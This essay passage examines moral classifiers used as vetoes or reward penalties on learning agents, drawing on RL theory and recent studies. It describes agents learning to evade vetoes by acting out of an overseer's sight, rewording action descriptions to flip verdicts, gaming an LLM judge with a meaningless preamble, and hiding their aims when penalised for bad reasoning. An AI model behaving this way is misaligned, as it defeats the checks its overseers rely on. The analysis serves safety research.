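Some agents can learn to avoid a veto. Langlois and Everitt proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) that this depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning eventually arrives at the values it would have reached without a veto, because each update uses the value of the best next action, even if the veto would block it. Such an agent has no incentive to get around the veto, but it keeps returning to the shop for a ring it can't take. Methods that search directly for the policy that earns the most reward do create that incentive. An agent trained this way can learn to favor actions that don't trigger the veto, or to seek situations where the veto is weaker, such as out of an overseer's sight. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated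 a learned filter on its actions. The theft in the shop doesn't require the agent to learn a way around the veto, because the agent just takes the best option left.

### The same error under a penalty and under a veto

What an error does to behavior also depends on whether the verdict changes the agent's reward or its choice.

| Error | Reward penalty | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | The agent learns the act at its full reward and keeps doing it until retraining | The act stays available until someone corrects the classifier |
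| False alarm | The agent still acts if the reward outweighs the penalty | The agent almost never acts, even if the task depends on it |
| Group bias | The effect can vanish or become total, depending on the size of the penalty | The effect roughly matches the classifier's error rates |

Penalties and vetoes each have one advantage in handling harms that the classifier misses. A penalty comes after the action, so the classifier can judge the outcome, as with the unmarked lever. A veto is easier to repair because correcting the classifier takes effect at the agent's next choice, whereas an agent that learned from faulty penalties has to learn again.

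Suppose the classifier wrongly flags "call jeweller", whose Q-value is 6. A small reward penalty might lower this to 5.5, and the agent would still call more often than it left the shop. A veto would lower it to −4, and the agent would be stuck if the game continues only after the player calls the jeweller. The small penalty therefore does less damage when the classifier is wrong. But the program can't tell a false alarm from a correct flag, so a penalty this small also leaves the most profitable harmful actions profitable.

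Group bias is the least obvious of the three. Suppose a help-desk agent earns one point for each request it handles and nothing for declining. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of requests from one group of people and 20% from another. Under a veto, the agent declines the two groups' requests at those same rates, which is unfair and would be visible in a log.

Suppose the agent can tell the two groups apart but can't predict which requests the classifier will flag. Under a reward penalty of 3, handling a request brings 0.85 points on average for the first group (1 − 0.05 × 3) and 0.40 for the second. Both averages are positive, so the agent learns to handle every request, or to put the second group last if it is too busy to handle them all. Under a penalty of 10, the averages are 0.5 and −1, and the agent learns to turn the second group away entirely. A fourfold difference in error rates can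 therefore lead to no difference in treatment or to complete exclusion, depending on a penalty that the designer may have chosen with only theft in mind.

Biased misses differ because they influence whom the agent harms. If the classifier flags an act against one person but passes the same act against another, an agent that gains equally from both will harm the second person under either design. Even a tiny gap can have this effect, and the nine-point gap between Lauren and Ruth in one ETHICS classifier's scores would be enough.

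A classifier that judges one command at a time can miss harms caused by inaction, even if it judges every command correctly. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) imagines a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It should not push anyone into the river, and it should rescue anyone who has fallen in. A program can enforce the prohibition by removing moves that would cause a collision. The duty to rescue is harder to enforce because each step towards the delivery address is acceptable on its own, and the robot has to know how to carry out a rescue. Dargasz therefore trains the robot to rescue people as a separate task. A veto built on a moral classifier provides no such training. Reward shaping could provide it through a bonus for rescues, but only if the classifier recognises good acts as reliably as bad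 ones.

### When the agent writes the description

In the Infocom games, a fixed template turned each command into a sentence, so the agent could change the verdict only by choosing a different command. An agent built on a language model can often write the description itself. It can then take the same action but describe it differently, so instead of 20 ways to steal a ring, it can try any sentence about taking one. The classifier's errors on those sentences will be closely related, but small changes in wording can still reverse a verdict. Visitors to Ask Delphi did this by adding a friendly phrase or stating a benefit.

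Training can find phrases that win a judge's approval without anyone designing them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote the instructions of a system that had to explain its decisions, while a language model judged the explanations. The optimizer made every explanation open with a stock preamble full of terms the judge gave weight to. The preamble added no meaning, but the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The researchers had tuned the judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set.

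The obvious remedy is to have other software write the description from a record of what happened, but this removes the agent's reasons along with its excuses. The description needs to include that somebody killed a bear to save a child, for example, and often only the agent can supply the purpose of an action. A designer could check the agent's stated purpose against the record, though this takes more work and won't always be possible. Penalising the agent for bad reasons is riskier. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that strong penalties on undesirable reasoning have led models to hide their aims behind harmless-looking text. It also warns that every extra term in a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

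### Training on a moral judge's scores

The evidence from maths shows the mechanism clearly, but a moral judge might do better or worse. Two other studies are closer to the moral case, and their results are mixed.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged them in pairs, and it received more reward for the winning arguments. The judge was decent at the start, agreeing with human raters 78.5% of the time when it preferred the same argument in either order.

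Training made the model more decisive but didn't improve its moral judgment. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. It sided with the narrator of a personal conflict, whichever party was narrating, about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted a user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its prose changed most. The judge favored words such as "must" and "should", and the model learned to use more of them.

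These are modest changes in a small model, and the reward was for good arguments rather than correct verdicts, but they still weaken one of the better tools for auditing a classifier. Delphi's reversals under rewording had exposed many of its mistakes without anyone having to decide the right answer. A model can evidently learn to stop reversing itself without getting more answers right, so after training has made a model more consistent, its consistency is poor evidence of sound judgment.

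*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* reports more favorable results. Its agents earned part of their reward from Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for their moral reasoning. The study then tested them on new scenarios, some with added instructions to adopt an amoral persona. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, these instructions worsened choices about a sixth as much as they did without moral training. Otherwise similar training with random rewards gave no such protection, so the protection depended on something in the judge's scores. Role-playing as a fictional character still worsened choices to some extent.

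The same kind of training lowered the large model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS items from 78.0% to 66.5%. The judge itself probably didn't cause the drop, since rewarding cooperative actions without judging reasoning produced the same drop, and two smaller models showed no drop. Still, the agent became better at resisting bad instructions and worse at predicting ordinary moral judgments, so a designer who measured only one of these abilities would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

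Nobody checked the study's judge against human judgments, and agents could also have gained points through style alone, for example by naming ethical theories or hedging more while choosing the same actions. The judge did score whether the reasoning supported the action, which would have limited such gains but not prevented them.

### Written principles in place of crowdsourced judgments

For large language models, written principles have taken over much of the role researchers once imagined for classifiers like Delphi. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. It explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. People can read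 and dispute these principles, unlike Delphi's parameters. But a language model still has to apply them, and where its rankings serve as a reward, the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes, as it could with a classifier's. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not match the document. It also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical aims, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.
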